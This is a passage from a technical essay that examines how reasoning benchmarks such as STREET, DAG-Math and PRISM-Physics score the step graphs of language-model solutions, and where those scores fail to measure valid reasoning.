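| 25 retrieved from the full collection | 39.9 / 3.8 | 7.4 / 2.9 | 35.9 / 7.1 | 2.9 |

The first row shows why separate scores are useful. Choosing the facts was almost trivial when there were no others to choose, so nearly all the model's errors came from combining them. In the last row, the search found only 66.1% of the necessary facts on average. The model could not have produced the reference tree without the missing facts, however well it reasoned, so the low scores in that row don't by themselves show a collapse in reasoning.

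The whole-tree score also falls quickly with length, because each additional step is another chance to fail. In the second condition, 79.3% of the trees with one step were perfect, compared with 17.9% of those with two steps and none of the 79 with five or more. Differences in whole-tree scores between two benchmarks therefore partly reflect how long their problems are.

### STREET's scores

STREET also starts with a strict score, but adds one that gives credit for a near miss. Answer accuracy is the share of right answers. Exact graph accuracy is the share of solutions whose graph matches the reference in every node and edge. Graph similarity depends on the edit distance, the smallest number of changes that turns one graph into the other. A change can insert, delete or replace a node or an edge, and each counts as 1. If the model's graph has $N_p$ nodes and $E_p$ edges, the reference graph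 has $N_g$ and $E_g$, and the edit distance is $\delta$, then

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{\delta}{\max(N_p + E_p,\; N_g + E_g)}.$$

The clips graph has 13 elements, six nodes and seven edges. If a model leaves out only the edge 1→5, its graph has 12 elements and needs one edit to match the reference. The model's graph gets an exact accuracy of 0 and a similarity of 1 − 1/13, or about 0.92.

Finding the smallest number of changes can take a very long time because it may require trying every way of pairing the nodes. Two graphs with 20 nodes each have more than two billion billion pairings. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore use an approximation. If it finds more changes than necessary, the similarity score will be too low.

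Other papers define similarity differently. *Can We Trust LLM's Logic?* (2026) finds its pairing with the Hungarian algorithm, a fast method for finding the assignment with the lowest total cost. The paper also divides the edit cost by the average number of nodes in the two graphs, without counting edges. By that rule, the missing edge in the clips graph would count for 1/6 instead of 1/13, before a further adjustment. Similarities from two papers are comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

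A wrong answer sets both of STREET's graph scores to zero, however good the rest of the graph is. In this benchmark, a reasoning graph is meant to explain why a particular answer is right, and a graph that ends in a different answer can't do that. In the formula, changing the answer node has an infinite cost.

This rule makes the graph scores harder to interpret as measures of reasoning. The model that misread 48 as 40 took valid steps to a wrong answer, but it would get zero on all three scores, as would a model that made one mistake in the last line. In T5's wrong answers on SCONE, the toy-world problems, about 74% of the steps matched the reference but earned no credit.

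### What T5 and GPT-3 scored

Ribeiro and colleagues published results for two models in 2023. They trained a version of T5 with 770 million parameters on each dataset, and gave GPT-3 only the examples in its prompt. All figures are percentages:

| Source of questions | T5: right answers | T5: exact graphs | T5: similarity | GPT-3: right answers | GPT-3: exact graphs | GPT-3: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
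| ARC (science) | 93.5 | 17.1 | 44.1 | 72.9 | 1.7 | 15.1 |
| SCONE (toy world) | 69.6 | 60.0 | 67.0 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| GSM8K (maths) | 10.4 | 0.7 | 5.4 | 34.8 | 0.7 | 16.0 |
| AQUA-RAT (maths) | 28.7 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 40.2 | 0.0 | 5.2 |
| AR-LSAT (law-school puzzles) | 28.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 19.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

Both models are now obsolete, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but they illustrate well what affects the scores.

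T5's similarity was 44.1% on science and 5.4% on GSM8K, and most of that gap comes from the rule that wrong answers score zero. Dividing the similarity by the share of right answers gives the average for right answers alone, which is about 47% for science and 52% for GSM8K. T5 rarely got a maths problem right, but when it did, its graph was about as close to the reference as in science.

The 93.5% for science is also less impressive than it looks, because the questions come with the relevant facts. One question is which event happens on a daily cycle. One of the attached facts is that the sun rises and sets once per day, and only one of the four options mentions the sun rising. A model could choose that option by matching words, without deriving anything.

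### Why these scores are a poor estimate of invalid reasoning

Subtracting 17.1 from 93.5 gives the roughly 76% of science questions on which T5 got the answer right but departed from the reference graph. Some of those graphs surely contained invalid steps, but others may have differed only in a missing citation, an unusual phrase, a different division into steps, or a valid route that the annotators didn't take. The 76% is therefore not a measure of how often T5 reasoned badly.

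Dalvi and colleagues examined 50 trees that EntailmentBank's scoring had marked as imperfect and judged about a quarter of them valid. Chen and colleagues did the same with 50 trees from a later model and judged 10% valid. Both samples are small, but it seems clear that the scoring's error rate isn't negligible and varies between models.

Human experts don't reliably match the reference graphs either. Ribeiro and colleagues gave expert annotators 100 test questions with the right answers and asked them to write the graphs from scratch. The experts' graphs scored lower on AQUA-RAT and the law-school puzzles than on the other tasks, mainly because those answers can be explained well in several ways. On GSM8K, the models' graphs for right answers scored about as well as the experts', even though almost none of the models' graphs matched the reference exactly.

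The scoring can also give credit for invalid steps. The reference solution to the problem about the birds contains a mistake, so a model that made the same mistake would get full marks for that step, while a model that avoided it would get none.

Graph similarity gives partial credit, but it can rank an invalid solution above a valid one. The model that wrote that half of 48 is 22 and that 48 plus 22 is 72 reached the right answer with the right edges, so only the text of two nodes needs changing, and its similarity is 1 − 2/13, or 0.85. The single line 48 + 48/2 = 72 is valid, but the obvious repair needs six changes: add node 4 and its three edges, remove the edge 2→5, and change the numbers in node 5. An algorithm can save one change by turning statement 2 into node 4 and inserting a new statement 2, which is allowed as an edit even though it makes no sense as an argument. The similarity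 is therefore 1 − 5/13, or 0.62. Two false calculations lower the similarity less than one merged step does because the edit distance counts how many elements differ, regardless of whether any conclusion follows.

### Results for newer models

Chen and colleagues ran GPT-4 on 50 questions from each of four STREET datasets and reported the best result from three prompting methods. On GSM8K, it got 94% of the answers right but only 10% of the graphs. On AQUA-RAT, the figures were 78% and 4%. If exact graph accuracy measured valid reasoning, 42 of GPT-4's 47 right answers on GSM8K would have come from invalid reasoning. Chen and colleagues attribute the low graph scores to hallucination, but their figures don't support that explanation over the simpler one that GPT-4 had seen only a few examples of how the annotators wrote their graphs.

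Results from their own model, a small T5 they trained on STREET's graphs, support the simpler explanation. The model answered only 21.4% of the GSM8K questions correctly, but 13.4% of its graphs matched the reference exactly. It therefore matched the reference on more than half of its right answers, compared with about a tenth for GPT-4. Since the T5 is much weaker at math than GPT-4, its higher match rate probably comes from having learned the annotators' habits rather than from sounder reasoning.

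More recently, Liu, Fu and Wu tested nine models on 2,417 questions from MuSiQue, a dataset in which each answer requires two to four look-ups. In the easiest condition, each model received the correct sub-questions and their answers and only had to draw the edges. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced the complete set of edges on 98.6% of the questions, GPT-5 on 96.7%, and the small Llama-3.1-8B on 38.8%, partly because it too imitated the example in the prompt. Exact matching is therefore no longer a hard test for the stronger models when the nodes are fixed.

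Scores fell when the models had to write the whole graph themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 96.0% of the reference steps and 89.0% of the edges, and GPT-5 recovered 93.4% and 80.9%, even though a lenient rule counts an edge as found if any path connects the two nodes. Part of the drop must come from poorer graphs, since questions with more look-ups had lower scores. But the models also had to choose their own wording and division into steps, and here too the scores can't be used to tell whether a choice was bad or merely different from the reference.

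Both of those models date from 2025, but a test of extraction that included four models from 2026 points to a similar limit. In *ReasoningLens*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave five models 130 long traces and asked them to graph the main moves in each, such as breaking a problem down or abandoning an approach. The graphs' similarity to the reference ranged only from 68.0% for Qwen3-32B to 72.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The same two models differed much more in finding errors that the team had planted in the traces, with F1 scores of 66.3% and 82.3%. This suggests that extracting the structure of a trace and finding its errors are largely separate abilities.

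## Must steps come in a certain order, and must every step be used?

A reference graph specifies which premises each step needs, but it often allows the steps to come in several orders. It also doesn't determine how to treat a correct step that the model never uses. Scorers have separate tests for step order and unused steps, but neither measures whether the steps are valid.

### The order test

An order is acceptable if every premise comes before the conclusions that use it, which makes it a topological order. Checking this takes one comparison per edge:

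1. Number the statements in the order in which the model wrote them.
2. For each edge, compare the number of the premise with the number of the conclusion.
3. If the premise has the higher number, count the edge as backward.
4. Divide the number of backward edges by the number of edges compared.

The violation rate is the share of edges that point backwards. It is 0 for every acceptable order. An edge can be checked only if the model wrote both statements it connects, so a rate of 0 means little if half the solution is missing.

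Suppose Ana packs 6 boxes of 8 cups and breaks 3 cups, while Ben packs 5 boxes of 10 cups and breaks 4. To find how many cups survive, a model works out that Ana packed 48 (step A1) and has 45 left (A2), that Ben packed 50 (B1) and has 46 left (B2), and that 91 cups survive in all (C). Five steps have 120 possible orders, but C has to come last, A1 has to come before A2, and B1 before B2. Only six orders meet these conditions:

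- A1, A2, B1, B2, C
- A1, B1, A2, B2, C
- A1, B1, B2, A2, C
- B1, B2, A1, A2, C
- B1, A1, B2, A2, C
- B1, A1, A2, B2, C

If the reference uses the first of these, a scorer that demands the same order rejects five sound solutions.

Giving partial credit for a similar order doesn't solve the problem. Kendall's tau, a common measure of similarity, takes the number of step pairs in the same order, subtracts the number in the opposite order, and divides by the total number of pairs. Identical orders score 1 and a complete reversal scores −1. A solution that deals with Ben first (B1, B2, A1, A2, C) scores 0.2 against the reference. A solution that puts A2 before A1 scores 0.8, even though it gives Ana's 45 before the 48 it depends on. The violation rate ranks the two correctly, at 0 for the first and 1/4 for the second.

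But an argument can still be valid when some of its edges point backwards. If a model writes the answer, 91, and then gives the working, two of the four edges point backwards, but every step is valid and a reader can follow the argument. The backward edges do show that the 91 didn't come from the written working, which didn't exist yet, so they are a reason to question whether the text is faithful.

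### Circular arguments that pass

Some formats, including STREET's numbering and the format in *DAG-Math*, allow a step to cite only earlier steps. Every edge then points forward, so the violation rate is 0 for any text, including a circular argument.

Take the problem of the boy with 60 toy vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. A model could number a circular solution like this:

1. There are 20 trucks.
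2. So there are 40 cars (from 1).
3. Together that makes 60, as the question requires (from 1 and 2).
4. So there are 20 trucks (from 3).

The graph has no cycle because statements 1 and 4 are separate nodes. If a scorer merges them, the edges run 1→2→3→1, and no topological order exists. The scorer can also catch the circular reasoning by comparing every statement that has no premises with the question. Statement 1 is presented as a given fact, but it is not in the question.

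An early assumption can be valid. In a proof by contradiction, a model assumes the opposite of what it wants to prove and derives something impossible. *DAG-Math* treats the conclusion as depending on that whole sub-argument, which creates no cycle. A model may also guess 20 and check that it fits, as long as it shows that no other number does. If the four lines above are read as a guess and check, they lack a step but aren't circular. Plain edges can't show this difference because they don't mark which statements are assumptions.

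### The order of premises in the question

The order test applies to the steps the model writes. Other experiments reorder the premises in the prompt, which should not change the answer. *LGMT* (2026), a method for testing the reliability of models' reasoning, includes premise reordering among its changes that preserve the logical content. If accuracy drops after such a change, the model is sensitive to how the problem is presented, whatever the order of its own steps.

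In early 2024, the order in which a prompt listed its rules had a large effect on models' accuracy. In *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) generated logic problems from made-up words, with rules such as "If fum, then wozz". They counted an answer as correct only if the whole proof was valid. When a proof needed 12 rules and the prompt listed them in the order of the proof, GPT-4-turbo solved 96.5% of problems and Google's PaLM 2-L solved 88.0%. With the rules in an order unrelated to the proof, the figures fell to 82.0% and 65.5%. With the order fully reversed, they were 84.0% and 57.5%.

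Judging by the errors, a possible cause is that models tended to apply the rules in the order the prompt listed them. When the next rule needed a fact they hadn't yet derived, they often invented it. PaLM 2-L invented facts in 8.5% of its proofs with the rules in proof order and in 30.0% with the order reversed. A bad order in the prompt thus led to more invalid steps in the output.

The same team also rewrote 220 maths problems from GSM8K with the sentences in a different order. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 85.0%, and GPT-3.5-turbo's from 67.3% to 51.8%. A random reordering would probably lower accuracy less, because the team searched through the possible orders for one that made a model fail. Some of the rewritten problems are harder for people too. In one, the sentence about a man losing 10 banknotes on the way home comes after the sentences about what he did at home, so a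 hasty reader would subtract the banknotes last.

These models are long obsolete, and newer results are mixed. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) nearly repeats the original comparison with four open reasoning models. Each problem was a list of either-or conditions, and the model had to determine whether all of them could hold at once. Shuffling the list made a statistically significant difference for every kind of problem, but it made one kind easier, perhaps because grouping related conditions had led the models to guess the structure wrongly.

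In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025), shuffling raised GPT-4o's score by about 8 points and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by about 16. GPT-4o's gain may not reflect better reasoning, since it answered "yes" less often after the shuffle and the right answer was usually "no".

The most recent test does not show whether order still matters. Jiang and Zhai (2026), in *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave models lists of statements such as "Amy is in front of Bob", covering between 4 and 1,024 people, and asked which of the two people at the ends was in front. Reshuffling the lists changed the accuracy of the GPT models by at most 1.4 points. However, the original lists were already in random order, so reshuffling them should hardly change the average, even for a model that does much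 better on a sorted list.

The test of wording is more informative. Rewriting the premises the other way round, as in "Bob is behind Amy", lowered GPT-4.1's score by a further 9.1 points, and GPT-5's by a further 11.2 with its reasoning set to the minimum. More reasoning almost removed the problem. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 got 99.9% of the original questions right and 99.4% of the reworded and reshuffled ones. Without reasoning, it got 77.1% and 82.6%, respectively.

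Even this doesn't show that GPT-5.4 can follow a chain of a thousand premises, because the questions have a shortcut. The person at the front is never behind anyone, so a single premise about either end settles the answer. Jiang and Zhai also found a large gap on separate lists of 2,048 people, where GPT-5.4 at high effort got 94.0% of the original questions right but 65.0% of the altered ones. Those lists used a different method of rewording, so their length may not be the cause of the gap.

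The order of premises still affects some reasoning models, but the large, consistent drops in performance reported in 2024 are poor evidence about today's strongest models.

A model may also give the same answer for every order without treating the orders alike internally. Tao (2026), in *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, gave 16 small models lists of facts such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, each in 50 different orders, and asked for results such as G(F(3)). Internal activity separated the orders more clearly in the more accurate models. The rank correlation between accuracy and separation was 0.86 in one of the two settings with two-step problems. With three-step problems it was 0.62, and the link became inconclusive once Tao allowed for model size. Stable answers are therefore weak evidence that a model has turned the premises into a single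 graph that doesn't record their order.

### Training on reordered steps

If a derivation has several acceptable orders, a model that sees only one of them in training may learn to default to that order. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does*, tried to prevent this by shuffling the premises in the training questions and reordering the steps in the solutions. To reorder the steps, they had GPT-4o-mini write step-by-step solutions and list the earlier steps that each step needed. A program then generated other topological orders of the same steps.

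The team trained three models of 7 to 13 billion parameters on three sets of logic questions. Shuffling the premises raised average accuracy by 7 to 14 points over ordinary training. Reordering the steps raised it by 1 to 5 points over training on the same solutions in their original order.

To test whether the dependencies mattered, the team also scrambled the steps at random, so that some conclusions came before their premises. Accuracy was lower than with the acceptable orders in 15 of 18 comparisons, by about two points on average. The largest drop, from 76.9% to 69.2%, was on FOLIO, a set of questions that people wrote and annotated in formal logic.

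Models trained with the scrambled solutions still beat models trained only on the original solutions in 11 of the 18 comparisons. Some of the benefit of reordering may therefore come from extra training text, whatever its order. The team ruled this out for premise shuffling by comparing models after equal amounts of training, but it reports no such check for step reordering. Combining premise shuffling with step reordering usually gave lower accuracy than reordering the steps alone.

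The study also offers a useful measure of how much freedom a derivation allows:

$$\text{Topological Freedom Index} = \frac{\text{number of acceptable orders}}{\text{number of all possible orders}}.$$

For the cups problem, the index is 6/120, or 0.05. About half of the FOLIO solutions had an index below 0.1, while 44% of the RuleTaker solutions had an index of at least 0.9, which He and colleagues interpret as a looser structure.

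That reading is too generous, because a single dependency between two steps rules out the half of all orders that put those steps the wrong way round. An index above 0.5 is possible only if no step depends on another, so 44% of the RuleTaker solutions either had just one step or had no recorded link between their steps. He and colleagues acknowledge that the high values may point to poor solutions. If GPT-4o-mini missed some of the links, some of the orders counted as acceptable were not.

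### When every step must lead to the answer

*DAG-Math* uses the order rule to describe how a model writes a solution. A statement becomes available once all its parents (its direct premises) have appeared. The model repeatedly picks an available statement and adds it to the text until it reaches a final answer, so the solution is always in topological order.

A solution whose steps are in a valid order may still contain detours. One problem in the paper is to find how many whole numbers $k$ from −300 to 300 give the equation $2\log(x-1) = \log k$ exactly one real solution. The answer is 300, one for each positive $k$. A model might first claim that there are always two solutions, then correctly find that only one is admissible, and end with 300. Each statement comes after its parents, but the first claim contributes nothing to the answer.

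To exclude such detours, *DAG-Math* requires a solution to be logically closed: each statement except the final answer must be used in at least one later step. The rule covers facts copied from the question as well as the model's own steps. In a closed solution with a single final answer, every other statement is an ancestor of that answer, because a path that follows the edges forward from any statement can't loop and can stop only at the answer.

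A solution counts as "perfect reasoning" if it is logically closed and its answer is right. For a problem with $N$ sampled solutions, let $c_i$ be 1 if solution $i$ is closed and 0 if not, and let $a_i$ be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if not. Then

$$\text{perfect reasoning rate} = \frac{c_1a_1 + c_2a_2 + \dots + c_Na_N}{N}.$$

The score for a whole benchmark is the average over its problems.

The perfect reasoning rate can fall far below ordinary accuracy. In a toy case, two chains of statements start from the same given fact, and one leads to the right answer and the other to a wrong one. Each chain has $L$ statements, including the shared one. At each step, the model picks at random between the next statements on the two chains. By symmetry, it reaches the right answer first half the time. But the solution is closed and right only if the model picks the correct chain at all $L-1$ choices,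 so the perfect reasoning rate is $(1/2)^{L-1}$. With six statements in each chain, that rate is about 3%, while accuracy is still 50%.

How steeply the perfect reasoning rate falls depends on the assumption that the model chooses between chains by coin toss. A real model is more likely to stay on the chain it has started. If it does so 95% of the time, the perfect reasoning rate for chains of 20 statements is about 20%, compared with about 1 in 500,000 for random choice. Accuracy is 50% in both cases. So the toy case proves that accuracy and the perfect reasoning rate can diverge, but not that they diverge this quickly in practice.

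### The graphs and the human check

The *DAG-Math* team built 2,894 closed graphs from competition problems in Omni-MATH, leaving out the hardest levels. OpenAI's o4-mini rewrote known solutions as single claims and chose the premises of each claim, and a third stage added written justifications. Other models and algebra software checked the results. When a graph wasn't closed, o4-mini tried again, and after repeated failures the team dropped the problem. The success rate fell from 96.0% for the easiest problems to 76.7% for the hardest ones included, so the graphs favour problems whose solutions fit the format.

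People then checked 50 randomly chosen graphs. Where possible, they translated each step into a line of code and compared the variables it used with the premises in the graph. The steps were correct in all 50 graphs and the premises in 49. With a sample this small, the true error rate could still be as high as about 10%.

In the one failure, the statement "Lauren plays basketball with her friends" appeared as a premise of the statement that she makes 10 baskets. The instructions required o4-mini to revise the premises until every step was used. Such a closure requirement can create false edges, because an easy way to meet it is to draw an edge from an unused statement to a later one.

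These graphs don't serve as reference graphs in the way that STREET's do. The team put four of them in the prompt as examples and asked five models to solve new problems in the same format, 32 times each. It then tested each solution for closure and a right answer. The problems came from three 2025 competitions: AIME, BRUMO and HMMT. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of right answers and the second is the perfect reasoning rate:

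| Model | AIME | BRUMO | HMMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.4 / 17.0 | 63.4 / 20.7 | 38.5 / 5.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 37.4 / 15.9 | 43.2 / 17.8 | 28.8 / 7.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 26.5 / 16.8 | 33.3 / 22.8 | 11.8 / 6.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 30.5 / 20.9 | 34.4 / 24.6 | 14.3 / 7.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 43.1 / 15.8 | 46.8 / 21.8 | 27.3 / 5.6 |

The first numbers vary widely within each column, but the second ones don't. The team concludes that some models get more answers right by searching among approaches, although the models are about equally able to reason perfectly.

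Length may explain much of the pattern. One unused statement is enough to fail the test, so longer solutions fail more often. On AIME, about 32% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's correct solutions were closed, compared with 63% of GPT-4.1's, but Gemini's correct solutions averaged 30 statements and GPT-4.1's averaged 16. If each statement before the answer had the same independent chance of being used, a chance of about 96% would produce Gemini's result and 97% would produce GPT-4.1's. By this rough calculation, the two models left statements unused at nearly the same rate.

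Letting the models think before answering raised both scores. On AIME, Gemini 2.5 Flash rose to 64.0% right answers and 35.9% perfect derivations, so the share of its right answers that had perfect derivations went from about 32% to 56%. Flash-Lite rose to 49.2% and 24.5%. The scores cover only the final written solution, not the thinking trace, so a model could explore dead ends while thinking and leave them out of its solution.

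The team also drew 128 solutions per problem from four of the models, and the gap between the two scores was statistically different from zero for each. The gap can't be negative, because every perfect derivation has a right answer by definition, and a single unclosed solution with a right answer makes it positive. Its size is therefore more informative than whether it differs from zero. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the gap was 36.3 points, with a confidence interval from 34.7 to 37.8.

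### Do the prompt and the parser change the score?

Changing the prompt's format, wording or worked examples had little effect. On AIME, GPT-4.1's perfect reasoning rate was 16.8% with the original prompt, 16.5% with the instructions in a table, 15.8% with the instructions reworded, and 15.9% with worked examples from a different family of models.

But all these prompts told the model to cite only earlier steps, leave out irrelevant steps, and use every step except the last in some later step. The score therefore partly measures how well a model follows formatting instructions. When GPT-4.1 wrote ordinary prose instead, it got almost as many answers right, but its perfect reasoning rate was lower.

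The choice of parser, the model that lists the premises of each step, made a larger difference. The team had three models parse GPT-4.1's AIME solutions:

| Who listed the premises | Solutions in the required format | Solutions in ordinary prose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 itself | 16.8% | 10.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking | 14.7% | 7.8% |
| o4-mini | 11.4% | 4.7% |

For ordinary prose, the rate more than halves from the first parser to the last, although the solutions and their answers are the same. A parser that misses one edge can make a closed solution appear unclosed. The team examined ten solutions that only GPT-4.1's parse had marked as closed, and judged its parse better than the others. This suggests the other parsers missed some edges, but ten solutions are too few to show which rate is most accurate.

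*DAG-Math* nevertheless calls closure an objective property of a solution, because a second score, which tolerates unused statements, barely changed between parsers. This score is the percentage of solutions that have a right answer and use at least a given share of their statements, averaged over every threshold for that share from 0% to 100%. Across the three parsers, it ranged from 24.9% to 25.5% in the required format and from 23.8% to 24.7% in prose.

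This stability isn't surprising, because the average over all thresholds equals the average share of statements used, with wrong answers counted as zero, and so depends mainly on accuracy. In the required format, dividing GPT-4.1's average of 25.5% by its accuracy of 26.5% shows that its correct solutions used about 96% of their statements on average. Yet 37% of those solutions failed the strict test. The few edges on which the parsers disagree barely change the lenient score, but the strict score depends on them.

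### Used does not mean valid

The clips problem shows how little closure has to do with validity. Each row below is a possible solution in which the model lists its premises correctly:

| Solution | Answer | Are the steps valid? | Order test | Closed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48/2 = 24, then 48 + 24 = 72 | right | yes | passes | yes |
| The same, plus the unused remark that 48 is even | right | yes | passes | no |
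| 48/2 = 22, then 48 + 22 = 72 | right | no | passes | yes |
| 48 misread as 40, then 40/2 = 20 and 40 + 20 = 60 | wrong | yes | passes | yes |
| "72", followed by the working | right | yes | fails | yes |

The second solution is sound but doesn't count as perfect reasoning, while the third counts as perfect despite containing two false calculations. The closure test checks whether anything follows from a statement, but not whether the statement itself follows from anything. A model could even copy the given facts from the question and then write 72, citing all of them. That solution would also count as perfect because it is closed, in order and right, although it leaves out all the work.

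The difference between accuracy and the perfect reasoning rate is therefore the share of solutions that were right but contained at least one statement with no recorded use. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on AIME, the difference was 35 points, or about two-thirds of its right solutions. This doesn't show whether those solutions, or the remaining third, contained any invalid steps.

*DAG-Math* is inconsistent about whether its scores measure the validity of a derivation. In an appendix, it assumes every step is correct, on the ground that other tools can catch individual errors. Elsewhere it describes the gap as the difference between finding the answer and "generating a perfectly valid derivation", but its scores can't measure that validity if they assume every step is correct.

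The paper's own worked example makes the point well. In a geometry problem from AIME 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly found that a seven-sided figure has an area of 588. Its solution had 33 statements, eight of them unused:

- Two gave the order of points along a line. Later steps relied on this information without citing it.
- Four were side calculations or comments that the solution didn't need.
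- Two were areas that the model had worked out for one method before it switched to another.

Only the last two are evidence that the model searched among approaches, which is what the team wants to detect, and even they aren't errors. Checking the final result is a good habit, but the check would fail the closure test for the same reason unless the model cited it in a later step.

A more questionable step in that solution passes the closure test, because the next statement uses it to compute the area. After the switch, the model placed corner C of a triangle at a distance of 42 from corner A, although an earlier statement had put the distance at 91. The area is still correct, because sliding C parallel to the opposite side AB doesn't change any of the areas involved. But the paper's summary of the step doesn't mention this reason, and without it the step contradicts the earlier statement.

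## What credit do partial and alternative solutions get?

Suppose a model sets up a physics problem correctly, derives half the formulas it needs, and then makes a mistake. Under STREET's rules, its graph would score zero because the answer is wrong. To give such a solution partial credit, a scorer has to decide how much of the reference solution the model has in effect completed.

### Credit for a formula and its ancestors

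*PRISM-Physics* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2025) uses a reference graph whose nodes are formulas to decide how much credit a solution gets. The problems come from a book of PhD qualifying-exam questions. A language model drafted the graphs from the book's solutions. Rules and a further model check then filtered out faulty drafts.

Here is a simple problem in the same style. A block slides from rest down a frictionless ramp of height $h$, leaves a table horizontally, falls a height $H$ and lands a distance $d$ away. A reference solution might contain five formulas:

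1. $E = mgh$, the block's energy at the top of the ramp
2. $E = \frac{1}{2}mv^2$, the same energy at the bottom
3. $v^2 = 2gh$, from 1 and 2
4. $H = \frac{1}{2}gt^2$, which gives the time of the fall
5. $d = 2\sqrt{hH}$, from 3 and 4, because $d = vt$

The scorer first finds the reference formulas that appear in the student's solution. It then adds all the ancestors of those formulas, on the ground that the student must have needed them. If $F$ is the set of reference formulas, $M$ the matched ones and $\text{Anc}(M)$ their ancestors, then

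$$\text{score} = \frac{|M \cup \text{Anc}(M)|}{|F|}.$$

Zhao and colleagues compare this rule with two simpler ones. Strict matching counts only the formulas the student wrote. Prefix credit counts everything in the reference list up to the last match.

| Formulas the student gets right | Strict matching | Prefix credit | Ancestor credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only 4 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| Only 3 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 |
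| 1, 2, 3 and 4 | 4/5 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| Only 5 | 1/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 |

Prefix credit gives 4/5 to a student who finds only the time of the fall, which is far too high because the student has made no progress on the block's speed. Strict matching gives only 1/5 to a student who writes just $v^2 = 2gh$, which is too low because the student probably did the energy calculation mentally. Ancestor credit gives reasonable scores in both cases.

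### How the scorer recognises a formula

Students can write the same formula in many ways, so the scorer compares the equations' solutions instead of their text. It first replaces physical constants and given values with standard forms. Then it picks one variable at random, assigns random numbers between 2 and 20 to the others, and solves both equations for the chosen variable.

For example, to compare $V = IR$ with $I = V/R$, the scorer might set $V = 12$ and $R = 4$ and solve each equation for $I$. Both give 3, whereas the false equation $V = I/R$ gives 48 and doesn't match. The scorer needs at least ten usable trials out of at most 40, and a single disagreement rejects the match.

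This is much better than STREET's comparison of the numbers in each step, which ignores the operations. It also gives the same result almost every time, unlike many language-model judges. But a correct solution can lose marks because the method misses formulas that are equivalent only in the context of the problem, such as an integral rewritten in terms of a different variable. Correct solutions can also lose marks because of the trouble Zhao and colleagues report with answers in words and with some vector and integral notation.

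### What the optimality theorem proves

The paper describes its scoring rule as provably optimal. The theorem concerns any rule that meets three conditions:

- Every matched formula earns credit.
- If a formula earns credit, so do its ancestors.
- Nothing else earns credit.

The first two conditions require credit for the matched formulas and all their ancestors, and the third forbids credit for anything more. Only the set of formulas that ancestor credit uses satisfies all three. The theorem correctly shows that the rule follows from the conditions, but it doesn't show that the second condition is a good one, which is the point in dispute.

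A companion theorem shows that each system of such credit corresponds to exactly one graph. It assumes that when matched formulas justify crediting another formula, one of them is always enough on its own. This doesn't mean that each formula follows from a single premise, since $d$ depends on both $v$ and $t$. It means that a match on $d$ alone justifies credit for $v$. (The paper's formal definition has earlier formulas justify later ones, but its explanation has it the other way round, and only the explanation fits the scoring rule.)

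The assumption is doubtful even in the ramp problem. A student with both $d$ and $t$ can divide to get $v$, but a student with only $d$ may have found $d$ some other way.

### Full marks for a guess

The last row of the table shows the main weakness of ancestor credit. A student who writes only $d = 2\sqrt{hH}$ gets 5/5, whether they derived, remembered or guessed it.

Worse, the rule can give credit for formulas that the student got wrong. Suppose a student writes $v^2 = gh$ and $H = \frac{1}{4}gt^2$. Both are false, but the errors cancel, and multiplying $v$ by $t$ gives $d = 2\sqrt{hH}$. The student gets full marks, including credit for the correct versions of formulas 3 and 4.

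The benchmark's instructions for drafting the graphs require that a correct final answer to a question earn the full score for that question. The score therefore can't be used to detect a correct answer given without a derivation, however bad the rest of the solution is.

The one problem that Zhao and colleagues print with its full graph gives a formula for an electric field and asks for (a) the density of the charge that produces the field and (b) the total charge. The graph has 24 formulas, and the first 23 are all ancestors of the last, $Q = 0$. Zero is an easy guess, and under the scoring rule a student who writes only "$Q = 0$" gets 24/24, including full marks for part (a), which they didn't attempt.

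This graph contains an invalid step, as does STREET's graph for the bird problem. The question gives a field proportional to $e^{-br}/r$, and formula 10 uses it correctly. Formula 12 cites formula 10 but gives a result that holds only for a field proportional to $e^{-br}/r^2$. The reference answer to part (a) is therefore wrong for the question as printed. The answer to part (b) is still correct because the total charge is zero for both fields.

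### What the physics scores mean

Zhao and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025. With high reasoning effort, GPT-5 had the best results on the text-only problems, with a step score of 54.13% and right final answers on 29.36%. All the models in the table below also had higher step scores than answer scores:

| Model | Right answers | Step score | Estimated step score of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
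| GPT-5 (high effort) | 29.4% | 54.1% | 35% |
| Grok-4 | 23.3% | 47.3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 23.4% | 41.4% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.4% | 27.4% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 23.8% | 14% |

The last column is a rough estimate that assumes every right answer got full marks, as the drafting instructions intend. Under that assumption, right answers account for 29.4 points of GPT-5's step score. The other 24.8 points come from the 70.6% of solutions with wrong answers, so those solutions must have averaged about 35%. Problems with several parts may not fit this calculation exactly.

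Seen this way, the step score adds useful information only about wrong answers. Grok-4 and DeepSeek-chat had almost the same share of right answers, but Grok-4's wrong answers came closer to the reference solutions. GPT-5's share of right answers fell from 37.8% on easy problems to 22.0% on hard ones, while the estimated score of its wrong answers stayed at roughly a third. When it failed, it seems to have completed a similar share of the solution on hard problems as on easy ones.

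The paper concludes that scoring only final answers "severely underestimates reasoning ability". But a model can get some of the partial credit with little reasoning. In the electric-field problem, one of the 24 formulas repeats the field given in the question, and others are standard textbook laws.

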